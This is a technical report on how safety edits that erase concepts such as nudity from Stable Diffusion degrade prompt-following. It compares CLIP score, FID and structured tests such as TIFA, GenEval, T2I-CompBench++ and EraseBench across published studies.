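The best-known early test is Winoground, from 2022. It has 400 items, each made of two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. To pass an item in full, a model must give each picture a higher score with its own caption and each caption a higher score with its own picture. Random scores would pass one time in six. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that CLIP assigned attributes to objects so arbitrarily that it could be treated as a bag-of-words model, according to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025). According to Lo, even strong models score near chance on Winoground and on ARO, another test of this kind.

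Word order may not explain every failure. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites evidence that some Winoground items are hard because the objects are small or out of focus. SugarCrepe, a later test, pairs ordinary COCO photographs with a true caption and a fluent false one that replaces, adds or swaps something. Models do much better on it overall, but Lo reports that they do worst on the swaps.

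Newer encoders have not solved the problem. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) tested SigLIP 2, a family of models that also learns by matching pictures to text, on Winoground items whose captions divide naturally into parts. The reported gains imply that SigLIP 2 originally passed 7.9% of these items in full and its largest version 8.8%, both below the one in six expected from random scores. A model can score below chance without reading the captions backwards. If it barely distinguishes two captions, one of the two pictures will tend to score higher with both, and the item fails. Splitting the captions and pictures into parts and matching the parts raised the pass rates to 21.6% and 20.6%.

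*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) tested 20 CLIP and SigLIP models on generated pictures of two or three objects with specified colours or positions. All of the models had trouble, though the SigLIP models had less. False captions that repeated an object or a colour from the true caption also misled them, so the weakness is not limited to swaps. Realistic backgrounds helped the models with positions but made it harder to match colours to objects.

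Different training can reduce this weakness. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) presents a model that matches attributes to objects better, on average, than earlier models built to do this. Many of those earlier models had trained on deliberately swapped captions, which often made them worse on ordinary material. A developer could replace CLIP with a model like this, but the new scores would not be comparable with published CLIP scores.

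### A scrambled church

CLIP can also be insensitive to how the parts of a picture are arranged. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (*Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, 2024) cut a picture of a church into small patches and shuffled them. A classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, while the CLIP similarity to the word "church" fell by only 10%.

This is a single picture, and the output of a classifier trained on intact photographs may change more than it should when a picture is scrambled. But nobody who asked for a church would accept the result. The similarity may stay high because the patches still contain pieces of stone, window and sky. A ten per cent drop is larger than it sounds, because the useful range of scores is so narrow. If the intact church had scored 0.28 (an assumed figure), its score would have fallen by 0.028, about a sixth of the way to the 0.111 scored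 by ESD's irrelevant pictures. That is still a small drop for a picture with no building left in it.

### When generator and judge share an encoder

Fuchi and Takagi edited Stable Diffusion 1.5, which encodes prompts with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14. If an evaluator also uses ViT-L/14 to compute the CLIP score, the same text encoder processes the prompt for both generation and scoring. Hessel and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP, which is a separate network but was trained on the same data in the same way.

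If the encoder gives nearly the same embedding to "a red church and a white temple" and "a white church and a red temple", the generator has little information about which building should be red and may get it wrong. The CLIP score has equally little information for detecting the mistake. A good test's errors should be independent of those of the system it tests, but here they are likely to coincide. The training data also link the two, since *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that OpenAI's CLIP was used to filter the two billion image-text pairs in LAION-2B, on which the first Stable Diffusion models were trained.

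This argument rests on how the systems are built, and two findings limit it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* traces the problem to the comparison between picture and text, not to either encoder. The text encoder may therefore preserve which object is red, even though the cosine reflects it poorly. Stable Diffusion also receives an embedding for every word fragment, whereas the CLIP score uses one for the whole text. So the generator may get details right that the score cannot confirm.

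Generators with additional text encoders make the same kind of mistake. Sbrolli and colleagues made their test pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which does not depend on CLIP alone, and checked them automatically. Of the pictures meant to show two objects in given colours, only 26% passed when the background was plain white and 36% when the scene was realistic. Some of the weakness would remain even if the generator and the model scoring it had nothing in common.

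Sharing a text encoder between the generator and the CLIP score matters most when the safety edit changes that encoder, as Safe-CLIP does. The evaluator then has to score the pictures with the original encoder, because an edited encoder that had moved "church" closer to temples could both lead the generator to draw a temple and give that picture a good score.

### What the score does well

The CLIP score is quick to compute. Hessel and colleagues processed about 4,000 picture-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, scoring 30,000 COCO pictures takes less than eight minutes. It also needs no reference pictures, so a developer can use it for prompts that no photograph illustrates.

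The CLIP score agrees well with people when the differences between captions are large. When a photograph had one right and one wrong caption, both written by people, the caption that people preferred scored higher in 99.3% of cases. When both captions were correct, this fell to 56.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Hessel and colleagues also collected 250 photographs that had never been online, to check that CLIP had not simply memorised them. The caption that most judges preferred scored higher in 86% of cases, compared with 93% agreement among the judges themselves. The score did poorly on news photographs (65%), whose captions often give names and circumstances that are not visible in the picture.

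All of these tests hold the picture fixed and vary the caption, whereas a safety check holds the prompt fixed and varies the picture, so the percentages may not carry over exactly. But the CLIP score still drops when a safety edit causes a large failure. For example, when ESD removed the Eiffel Tower from an image generator, the score for the Tokyo Tower fell from 0.283 to 0.177.

Another experiment by Hessel and colleagues resembles the example of the church and the temple. It compared COCO captions with copies in which one noun was replaced by a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". Across about 32,000 pictures, the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time, and people reach roughly 92% on a similar task. The CLIP score is thus usually sensitive to replacing one object with another, so if a safety check fails to detect the missing churches, averaging is the more likely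 reason.

### One church prompt in a hundred

Suppose that 1% of the prompts in a batch ask for a church. The original model's churches score 0.30 against "a church", and the temples that the edited model draws instead score 0.26. All three figures are assumptions, and 0.30 is slightly above the highest score that Fuchi and Takagi report, 0.286. If nothing else changes, the average over the whole batch falls by

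0.01 × (0.30 − 0.26) = 0.0004

or 0.04 on the 100-point scale. A paper that prints one decimal, as Yang and colleagues do, would usually show no change. With two decimals, 31.31 would become 31.27, and few readers would give that a second thought.

The average CLIP score moves in proportion to the share of pictures that change. FID against the original model's pictures shrinks with the square of that share, so it dilutes a rare change much more. But here only one picture in 100 changes, so the average CLIP score falls by a hundredth of the changed pictures' loss in score.

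Reporting more decimals would not solve the problem, because the average also varies by chance. This example also assumes that the scores of individual pictures have a standard deviation of 0.03. If the two models each generate 10,000 pictures from different random seeds, the difference between their averages will typically vary by about 0.0004, which is as large as the effect of losing every church.

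If the developer looks only at the church prompts, each model has just 100 pictures, a hundredth of the full batch, and the chance variation rises to about 0.004. But the difference is now the full 0.04, a fall from 30 to 26 on the 100-point scale. That is nearly ten times the chance variation, so the loss is obvious here even though it is hidden in the full batch. Using the same seeds for both models would probably reduce the chance variation in both calculations.

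### Adding a rival caption

A fall in CLIP score from 0.30 to 0.26 on church prompts shows that something has changed, but not what. The edited model might be drawing temples, or churches that are small and half hidden by fog. Scoring each picture against "a temple" as well can distinguish these cases. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| Picture | Score with "a church" | Score with "a temple" | Difference |
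|---|---|---|---|
| Church from the original model | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Temple from the edited model | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Foggy church from the edited model | 0.26 | 0.21 | +0.05 |

The temple and the foggy church have the same score with "a church", but the difference between the two caption scores is positive for one picture and negative for the other. Anything that lowers both scores equally, such as fog or an unusual style, cancels out. The difference is zero when the picture fits both captions equally well.

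Comparing one image's scores for two captions is closer to how CLIP learned, since its training only compared captions with competing ones. At CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, a difference of +0.05 gives "a church" a probability of 99.3% against "a temple", and a difference of −0.05 gives it 0.7%. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) recommends paying special attention to such differences because people mostly use CLIP for relative comparisons. The paper compares a right and a wrong picture for one caption, but the same reasoning applies to one picture with two captions.

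The developer can then report the share of church prompts whose pictures fit "a church" better than "a temple". The original model needs the same test. CLIP chose the wrong noun in about 13% of the cases that Hessel and colleagues tried, so even a generator that drew every church correctly might not reach 100%. Some captions may also score higher than others whatever the picture shows. The useful measure is therefore how far the edited model's share falls below the original's.

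The method depends on choosing suitable rival captions. If the edited model drew mosques, "a temple" might not reveal it, so a list of several building types would be safer. If it drew an empty hill, "a church" could still score slightly higher than every rival on the list. The absolute score would have to reveal that failure, which is a reason to report it alongside the comparison.

For prompts with several objects, *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (2024) scores the picture against each object separately and reports the lowest result. With the prompt "a church and a bicycle", a well-drawn bicycle can then no longer make up for a missing church. This method still doesn't check how many churches there are, what colour they are or where they stand. Checking colour would require comparing the picture with captions such as "a white church and a red temple" and "a red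 church and a white temple", which CLIP has trouble telling apart.

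## Do edited models that score well on FID and CLIP score fail when each detail of the prompt is checked?

A structured test checks separately whether each object, attribute, count or relation in the prompt appears in the picture. In 2026 two research groups ran such tests on edited versions of Stable Diffusion. Both found edited models that had lost much of their ability to follow prompts, although their FID stayed close to the original model's or improved. The CLIP score revealed these losses better than FID did, but it gave little indication of their size or which subjects they affected.

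### From a prompt to a list of questions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, use one model to turn a prompt into questions and another to answer them from the picture. They gave the language model GPT-3 fifteen worked examples. GPT-3 then listed the elements of each prompt, put each element into one of 12 categories and wrote two questions about it. For the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the questions include these:

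| Element | Category | Yes-or-no question | Question with choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | animal | Is this a dog? | What animal is in the picture? |
| wet | attribute | Is the dog wet? | Is the dog wet or dry? |
| standing | activity | Is the dog standing? | What is the dog doing? |
| next to | spatial relation | Is the dog next to the ocean? | Is the dog next to or in the ocean? |

Some generated questions are poor. For this prompt, GPT-3 wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, once with "beach" as the right answer and once with "ocean". To filter out such questions, Hu and colleagues have a second language model answer every question from the prompt alone, and they drop those where its answer differs from GPT-3's. A picture's score is the share of the remaining questions that the answering model gets right from the picture. On the eight questions above, a picture with a dry dog but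 everything else correct would score 75%.

The published test has 4,081 prompts, of which 2,000 are COCO captions and the rest come from collections of more difficult requests. They come with 25,829 questions, about six per prompt. When people rated 800 generated pictures for how well they matched the text, the rank correlation with TIFA was 0.60, against 0.33 for the CLIP score. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put things in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

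A prompt for "a church on a hill" would lead to questions such as "Is there a church?" and "What kind of building is this?", and an image of a temple would fail both. The developer doesn't have to suspect beforehand that the edit affects churches, as long as a test prompt mentions one.

### Tests that use an object detector

The prompts in *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) are simpler and follow fixed templates, as in "a photo of a white bottle and a blue sheep". The 553 prompts, with four pictures each, cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting from two to four, colour, relative position, and two objects in different colours. A detector finds the objects, and a program counts them or compares their positions. To check a colour, the program cuts out the object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to match the object to a colour name. Each cutout contains only one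 object, so CLIP cannot mix up the colours of two objects. A picture passes only if everything in the prompt is right.

GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while CLIP score agreed on 80% after Ghosh and colleagues tuned its threshold for each task. On counting, GenEval's agreement was 22 percentage points higher. But GenEval only uses object names from COCO's 80 classes, which include no buildings, so it could not detect that churches had become temples.

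Huang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *T2I-CompBench++*, cover a wider vocabulary, with 300 test prompts in each of eight categories. The scoring differs between categories:

- For colour, shape and texture, a question-answering model gives the probability of "yes" to questions such as "a green bench?" and "a red car?", and the program multiplies the probabilities. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, the picture scores 0.18.
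- For positions, a detector locates both objects and the program compares their centres. A depth estimate helps to decide which object is in front.
- For numbers, each kind of object earns half its credit by being present and half by having the right count. Asked for one pear and three knives, a picture with one pear and two knives scores 0.75.
- For other relations, such as one person talking to another, the score is simply the CLIP score.
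- For complex prompts, the score is an average of the CLIP score, the question-answering score and the detector score.

A 20% fall in the overall mean therefore doesn't imply that 20% fewer pictures are correct. *CompAlign* (2025) also points out that most of the prompts name at most two things, so the test barely covers crowded scenes.

### Eight earlier methods on TIFA

Yousaf and colleagues tested eight earlier safety methods and their own, SAGE, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. All the edits were meant to remove nudity or sexual content. DES, AdvUnlearn, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP retrain the text encoder. RECE, MACE and STEREO change the denoising network, and SLD changes the guidance. The researchers computed FID and CLIP score on 10,000 pictures for COCO prompts. For TIFA, they generated one picture per prompt, with the same random seed for every model, and used a newer question-answering model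 than Hu and colleagues used. The GenEval column averages four of its six tasks because the original model almost always fails the other two.

| Model | FID | CLIP score | TIFA | TIFA, food questions | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 60.8 |
| SAGE | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 83.5 | 59.8 |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 56.2 |
| SLD | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 82.3 | 58.4 |
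| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 56.7 |
| STEREO | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 79.4 | 46.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 54.2 |
| MACE | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 32.31 | 22.4 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 39.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 58.1 | 39.1 |

The main example is DES, whose FID is better than the original model's and whose CLIP score is only one point lower. A developer would normally report those scores as a success, but DES's TIFA score is 4.7 points below the original's. Accuracy drops by 1.2 points on spatial relations and 2.2 on attributes, but by 13.0 on food. The test has 911 food questions, so the model that answers them got about 118 more wrong for DES than for the original model.

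Chance is unlikely to explain the overall fall, even with one picture per prompt. A score that lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.76 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.43. With 4,081 pictures per model, chance would typically change the difference between two models by one point or less. DES's loss is nearly five times that, but SAGE's loss of 0.9 points could be chance.

Scores for the small categories are much less reliable. RECE's apparent gain of 8.7 points on shape, from 58.0 to 66.7, amounts to six more correct answers, because there are only 69 shape questions. Material, with 209 questions, is also too small for fine comparisons.

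Safety edits may lower scores more on longer prompts. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, judged by GPT-4o, the original model scored 56.1, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES scored 21% lower than the original model, compared with 6% lower on TIFA, but this test used only 100 prompts and a different judge.

### Seventeen edited models on two other tests

Three months earlier, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, had compared 16 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of them in two versions, for a total of 17 edited models. They tested all 17 on T2I-CompBench++ and most of them on GenEval. They computed FID on 10,000 COCO pictures, but CLIP score on harmless prompts from Six-CD, a collection made for testing concept removal. The table shows seven of the models.

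| Model | FID | CLIP score | T2I-CompBench++ mean | GenEval mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.87 | 0.247 | 0.321 | 0.459 |
| UCE | 18.24 | 0.241 | 0.324 | 0.440 |
| ACE | 18.34 | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.466 |
| ESD | 17.96 | 0.221 | 0.287 | 0.408 |
| MACE | 18.82 | 0.228 | 0.267 | 0.386 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.48 | 0.189 | 0.203 | 0.412 |
| SalUn | 22.97 | 0.201 | 0.166 | 0.137 |
| EraseDiff | 73.11 | 0.140 | 0.052 | 0.016 |

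ACE and AdvUnlearn have almost the same FID, 18.34 and 18.48, but ACE's mean score on T2I-CompBench++ equals the original model's, while AdvUnlearn's is 36.6% lower. SalUn is a more extreme case. Its FID rose by only 5.1, but when asked for a single object, it produced that object in 33% of pictures, compared with 93% for the original model. Komaei Koma and colleagues also found that it often drew the same dull backgrounds, such as brick walls, whatever the prompt.

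AdvUnlearn's failure did show in its CLIP score, which fell by 23.4%, compared with 4.6% for ACE. This fall may be larger than it would be on ordinary captions, because Komaei Koma and colleagues chose the Six-CD prompts partly to examine content close to what the edit removed. But AdvUnlearn's CLIP score also fell by almost 10% on the COCO prompts that Yousaf and colleagues used.

The measured damage from an edit depends a good deal on which structured test a developer picks. AdvUnlearn's score fell by 36.6% on T2I-CompBench++ but only 10.2% on GenEval, probably because it often leaves out the first object when a prompt names several. It scored as well as the original model on single objects, but its score for two objects fell from 0.351 to 0.199. Three of the five GenEval tasks that the study reports involve only one kind of object, whereas most T2I-CompBench++ prompts involve at least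 two. T2I-CompBench++ also multiplies probabilities, so a missing object lowers the score sharply.

Averages can hide losses in these tests as well. ACE's mean is unchanged because gains on texture and shape cancel out a 31.2% fall on spatial relations (left, right, above and below). Some of the percentages are also based on very few correct pictures. The original model's GenEval score of 0.033 for position corresponds to about 13 correct pictures in 400, so the 7.7% gain that the table gives another method, SPM, corresponds to one more correct picture.

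Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that methods which remove nudity thoroughly tend to harm the model's handling of other prompts, but their figures include exceptions. ACE removed nudity in 99.5% of the 200 prompts used to test removal, and UCE in 93.5%, and neither lowered the mean score on T2I-CompBench++. A safety edit can evidently work on direct requests and leave most of the model's ability to handle other prompts intact, which makes a test that can tell ACE from AdvUnlearn more important.

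### How much did the CLIP score really miss?

Yousaf and colleagues describe an "illusion of high utility" and blame both FID and the CLIP score for it. Their results table supports this claim better for FID than for the CLIP score. In the table above, the models rank in the same order by CLIP score as by TIFA, except that SLD and DES have the same CLIP score of 25.5.

For the eight earlier methods, the rank correlation with TIFA is 0.99 for the CLIP score, 0.83 for GenEval and 0.79 for FID. On these models, the CLIP score therefore agrees with TIFA more closely than GenEval, another structured test, does. FID ranks AdvUnlearn above SLD, although SLD scores 10.8 points higher on TIFA, and ranks DES above the original model.

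The results for the 17 models in the other study are similar. The rank correlation with the T2I-CompBench++ mean is about 0.9 for the CLIP score and 0.6 for FID. Much of FID's agreement comes from three badly broken models, SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff, which it correctly ranks last. Among the other 14, whose FIDs all lie between 17.4 and 19.2, its rank correlation drops to about 0.3, while the CLIP score's is still about 0.8. This comparison slightly favours the CLIP score, because one of the eight T2I-CompBench++ categories, non-spatial relations, consists of CLIP scores and another includes them. CLIP scores also vary within a narrow range, which explains why Komaei Koma and colleagues found non-spatial relations to be the most stable category. The small fall there is therefore poor evidence that edits leave such relations intact.

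A developer could easily underestimate the loss from the CLIP score. DES's score falls by one point, which is a 3.8% drop, while its TIFA score falls by 6.2%. The one-point fall is far larger than chance would produce with 10,000 pictures. It is also a noticeable part of the CLIP score's range, since a correct picture and an irrelevant one could differ by 15 points or less in the earlier experiments with the Eiffel Tower.

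CLIP score is less reliable when the differences between models are small. Yousaf and colleagues tested two partial versions of SAGE that both had a CLIP score of 26.2, but one scored 74.5 on TIFA and the other 76.0. The full version had a higher CLIP score than either, 26.4, but its TIFA score was between theirs.

The CLIP score on a whole batch also cannot show that food suffered most. Yousaf and colleagues argue that the score is insensitive even when computed by category, because DES's pictures scored about 0.30 in every category of TIFA prompts, including food. But these are scores after the edit, and testing the claim requires knowing how far each fell from the original model's score. CLIP scores differ between subjects for reasons unrelated to quality. If the original model's food pictures had scored 0.33 and its other pictures 0.31 (invented figures), a score of 0.30 everywhere would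 mean a drop of 0.03 for food and 0.01 for the rest, so the score would have reflected the extra damage to food. Also, a prompt for a red apple on a wooden table has questions about food, colour and material, so the same picture's score may count in several categories, which would pull their averages together.

The individual examples are more persuasive. In one, the edited model left out the yellow beak that the prompt asked for, and in another it drew vases in the wrong number or colours. The faulty pictures still received higher CLIP scores than the original model's correct ones. Yousaf and colleagues chose these examples to make their point, so the examples show that the error happens but not how often.

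A structured test does not remove the problem of averaging either. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred asks for a church and that a temple fails two of its six questions. The overall TIFA score then falls by

0.01 × 2/6 = 0.0033

or a third of a point, which chance could easily hide. The category scores would not help much, because a church would probably belong with objects, which have 7,854 questions. The advantage of TIFA is that every wrong answer belongs to a named element of a particular prompt. A developer can group the answers by element and find that most of the church questions have gone wrong.

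### Crowded embeddings

For methods that retrain the text encoder, Yousaf and colleagues blame the damage on the crowding and reordering of prompt embeddings described in the first section. To measure the crowding, they took the embeddings of the benign prompts in TIFA, scaled each to length 1 and measured how far they lie from their average m:

spread = average of |z − m|² over all prompts

where z is a prompt's embedding. For vectors of length 1 this equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between prompts. If the similarity averaged 0.5 before the edit, the spread would be 0.5, and an edit that cut the spread by a fifth would raise the average similarity to 0.6. DES does cut the spread by a fifth, to 0.80 of its original value, and AdvUnlearn cuts it to about 0.72.

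To measure the reordering, they list each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after the edit, then divide the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. With lists of five, the score is 4/6, or 0.67, if four neighbours stay the same, and 3/7, or 0.43, if three do. The average score for DES is 0.52. They call the combination of reduced spread and reshuffled neighbours "semantic collapse".

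Within DES, the categories whose embeddings contracted most also lost most on TIFA. The loss has a correlation of −0.86 with the remaining spread and −0.90 with the neighbour measure. Food had the lowest remaining spread, 0.68, and the largest loss. Both correlations are strong, but TIFA's results table has only 11 categories, and food is such an outlier that it must account for much of both correlations.

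Other results in the study suggest that this explanation is incomplete. AdvUnlearn reshuffles neighbours about as much as DES (0.50 against 0.52) but scores 8.5 points lower on TIFA. MACE does not retrain the text encoder, yet it is among the worst models in the table. As with DES, its worst category was food, which fell by 29.2 points. Something other than crowded text embeddings must have caused that fall, and it might also contribute to the loss of food in DES.

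### SAGE, the proposed remedy

A better test of the explanation is to prevent the crowding and see whether the prompts work again. SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) does this by adding two penalties to DES training. One applies whenever the spread falls below its original value. The other grows when the edit changes the pattern of a prompt's similarities to its 15 nearest neighbours.

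The neighbour penalty could undo some of the safety training, because the original arrangement of prompts also reflects how close each one is to nudity. Yousaf and colleagues therefore add the embedding of "nudity" to the edited embeddings before the comparison. In a trial on a smaller set of prompts, omitting this step raised the share of attacks that still produced sexual pictures from 1.1% to 4.3%.

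| Version | TIFA | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DES | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| DES with the spread penalty | 74.5 | 1.1% |
| DES with the neighbour penalty | 76.0 | 1.7% |
| SAGE (both penalties) | 75.4 | 1.2% |

Each penalty on its own recovers most of what DES had lost, which is much better evidence for the explanation than the correlations are. The original model scored 76.3 on TIFA, and 67.6% of the attacks on it succeeded. The neighbour penalty alone preserves the most, and adding the spread penalty preserves slightly less but improves safety.

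SAGE lowered TIFA more on Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 79.1 to 75.7, a loss of 3.4 points compared with 0.9 on version 1.4. Accuracy on food fell by 6.5 points. AlignGuard, an earlier method, scored slightly higher on TIFA at 75.9, but 36.5% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 12.2% against SAGE. Removing more content may also lower scores further. When Yousaf and colleagues extended SAGE to violence and other unsafe material on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the edited model's CLIP score was 24.9, compared with 26.5 for the original. In the table for version 1.4, a score of 24.9 would fall between DES and STEREO, which lost 4.7 and 6.4 points on TIFA.

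SAGE's developers also chose the tests, ran the competing methods and selected which results to emphasise, though they used public tests and public copies of the competing models. The study by Komaei Koma and colleagues provides a partial check on the damage done by earlier methods, since it covers three of the same methods and proposes no remedy of its own.

### Where the two studies disagree

Both groups tested AdvUnlearn, MACE and RECE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the change from each group's own original model. The T2I-CompBench++ changes in the middle column are based on the average of the eight category scores that Yousaf and colleagues list.

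| Method and measure | Yousaf and colleagues | Komaei Koma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn, FID | +3.44 | +0.61 |
| AdvUnlearn, GenEval | −10.9% | −10.2% |
| AdvUnlearn, T2I-CompBench++ | −38% | −36.6% |
| RECE, FID | +0.28 | −0.09 |
| RECE, T2I-CompBench++ | −7% | −5.1% |
| MACE, FID | +7.64 | +0.95 |
| MACE, GenEval | −40.5% | −15.9% |
| MACE, T2I-CompBench++ | −35% | −16.6% |

The two studies' structured test results for AdvUnlearn agree closely, but the increase in FID is more than five times as large in one study as in the other. The example of ACE and AdvUnlearn having nearly equal FIDs therefore depends on how Komaei Koma and colleagues computed FID. In the other study, FID would have given a developer some warning.

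The two studies' results for MACE differ on every measure. Komaei Koma and colleagues include relative position in their GenEval average and Yousaf and colleagues leave it out, but this cannot explain the gap, because MACE's fall in Komaei Koma and colleagues' study would still be 15.3% without that task. T2I-CompBench++ shows a similar gap, and the results for the other two methods agree well. The most likely explanation is that the groups tested different MACE models, perhaps with different settings or with more concepts removed.

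Reported scores for the unedited model also differ. Ghosh and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a score of 0.98 for single objects and 0.35 for counting. Yousaf and colleagues report similar scores of 0.981 and 0.369, but Komaei Koma and colleagues report 0.925 and 0.281. GenEval's overall score usually varies by only about 0.01 between random seeds, so a difference in how they generated or checked the pictures seems more likely than chance. This difference affects the original and edited models alike, so percentage changes are safer to compare than the scores themselves.

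### Newer generators

Nearly all of this evidence concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was a weak generator even before editing. In GenEval it drew two requested objects in 36% of pictures, put them in the right position in 1% and gave them the right colours in 7%, so an edit can hardly lower the position and colour scores. *RAISE* (2026), which describes a way of checking and refining pictures during generation, reports an overall GenEval score of 0.94, compared with 0.42 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A generator at that level has far more room to get worse, and a test of positions or paired colours could detect the decline.

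The tests already work on newer models, since Huang and colleagues ran T2I-CompBench++ on the unedited versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. Safety edits exist for both generators too. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* reports average removal rates of 96.8% and 93.2% across six concepts, but those figures don't measure how the edited models handle benign prompts. Neither of the two structured studies covers Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, and *eval-unlearn* (2026), a shared framework for testing edited models, still lists support for Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL as future work. SAGE's larger loss on version 2.1 suggests that results from version 1.4 may not carry over.

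## What happens to concepts close to the removed one, and do the standard scores show it?

A safety edit often damages concepts that resemble the removed one or tend to appear with it. After one edit that removed cats from Stable Diffusion, a classifier recognised a lynx in 12% of the pictures that should have shown one, down from 94%. FID is a poor measure of this damage and sometimes improves despite it. The average CLIP score is a better indicator, but it doesn't show which concepts were damaged.

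### Why removal spreads

Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, trace the problem to the weights that concepts share. Most methods, like ESD, train the edited model to treat the target as a neutral substitute, which means making this quantity small:

(edited model's prediction for the target − original model's prediction for the substitute)²

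This formula puts no limit on what happens to other prompts.

A simplified case shows how far the change can reach. Suppose one layer of the generator multiplies each embedding by a matrix W, and the developer makes the smallest possible change to W that gives the target's embedding c the output that used to belong to the substitute. Call the resulting shift in the target's output D. For any other embedding x of the same length, the output then shifts by

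D × cos(c, x)

Qiu and colleagues reported that "birthday suit" has a similarity of 0.61 to "nude", while "formal suit" has a similarity of 0.13. If an edit that removes "nude" shifts other concepts in proportion to their similarity, "birthday suit" would get 61% of the shift and "formal suit" would get 13%. "Birthday suit" should lose its meaning along with "nude", but "formal suit" should not. The percentages are only illustrative, because real edits involve many layers and some methods, including UCE, add terms that protect chosen concepts.

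Removing one concept can damage others that are not obviously related to it. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, removed the yellow cartoon character Pikachu from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then asked the original and edited models for ten pictures each of a banana. The original model drew a recognisable banana in eight pictures, and the model edited with ESD did so in two. In an example from another method, MACE, the banana was still there but had the wrong colour. Ten pictures are too few to rank the methods, but a fall from eight to two is unlikely to be due to chance.

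*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* reports that removing Van Gogh can disturb pictures of churches, which may be because he painted them. In the example where a church becomes a temple, the edit removed nudity, but removing an artist or a religious symbol would be more likely to cause this change.

### Testing the neighbours

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts for measuring this damage. Each concept to be removed is listed with neighbours that should survive. The candidates came from a language model and existing lists such as ImageNet, and people discarded those that generators already drew poorly. The researchers applied five editing methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, wrote more than ten prompts per concept and generated ten pictures per prompt. They used CLIP to classify which concept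 each picture showed.

The table gives the average retention accuracy for neighbours, which is the percentage of their pictures in which the classifier still recognised them. Receler adds small correcting layers to the denoising network.

| Kind of neighbour | Example | Original | UCE | MACE | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking object | remove cat, keep lynx | 85.0 | 82.7 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
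| Artist with a similar style | remove Van Gogh, keep Cézanne | 69.0 | 61.0 | 49.2 | 40.3 | 27.4 | 22.8 |
| Other half of a pair | remove lock, keep key | 88.5 | 86.1 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 64.6 | 57.5 |

EraseBench also covers members of the same category, such as goldfish and guppy. Accuracy in this group fell from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE, 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler.

UCE did the least harm in every row of the table, but it removed its targets less thoroughly than most of the other methods, and despite its good average, it caused one large loss. When it removed "goat", accuracy for sheep fell from 99% to 37%, while bighorn sheep stayed at 96%. When AdvUnlearn removed "goat", sheep remained at 95%, but ibex fell from 46% to 14%. A developer therefore can't predict from the target alone which neighbouring concept will lose accuracy.

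Receler, which reduced the share of lynxes the classifier recognised to 12%, also cut tigers from 100% to 27% and panthers from 84% to 15%. Yet the classifier still recognised every hot-air balloon and every house, whichever of the five methods had removed "cat". The usual check can miss the damage to nearby concepts because most pictures in a COCO batch show unrelated subjects.

Related concepts that remain recognisable may still look worse. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on detailed human ratings to score pictures for freedom from visible flaws. Removing "cat" lowered the score for pictures of related concepts from 87.7 to between 72 and 75 with all three methods they tested this way. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of pictures also preferred the original model's pictures to UCE's for overall quality and lack of distortion, but they saw less difference in how well the pictures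 matched their labels.

Amara and colleagues report neither FID nor an average CLIP score, so EraseBench doesn't show whether those scores would have missed the damage it measures. They also ran a question-based test, of the kind described in the previous section, on four removals. Accuracy for prompts without the target fell from 77.6% to 74.3% with UCE, 68.6% with AdvUnlearn and 67.9% with MACE.

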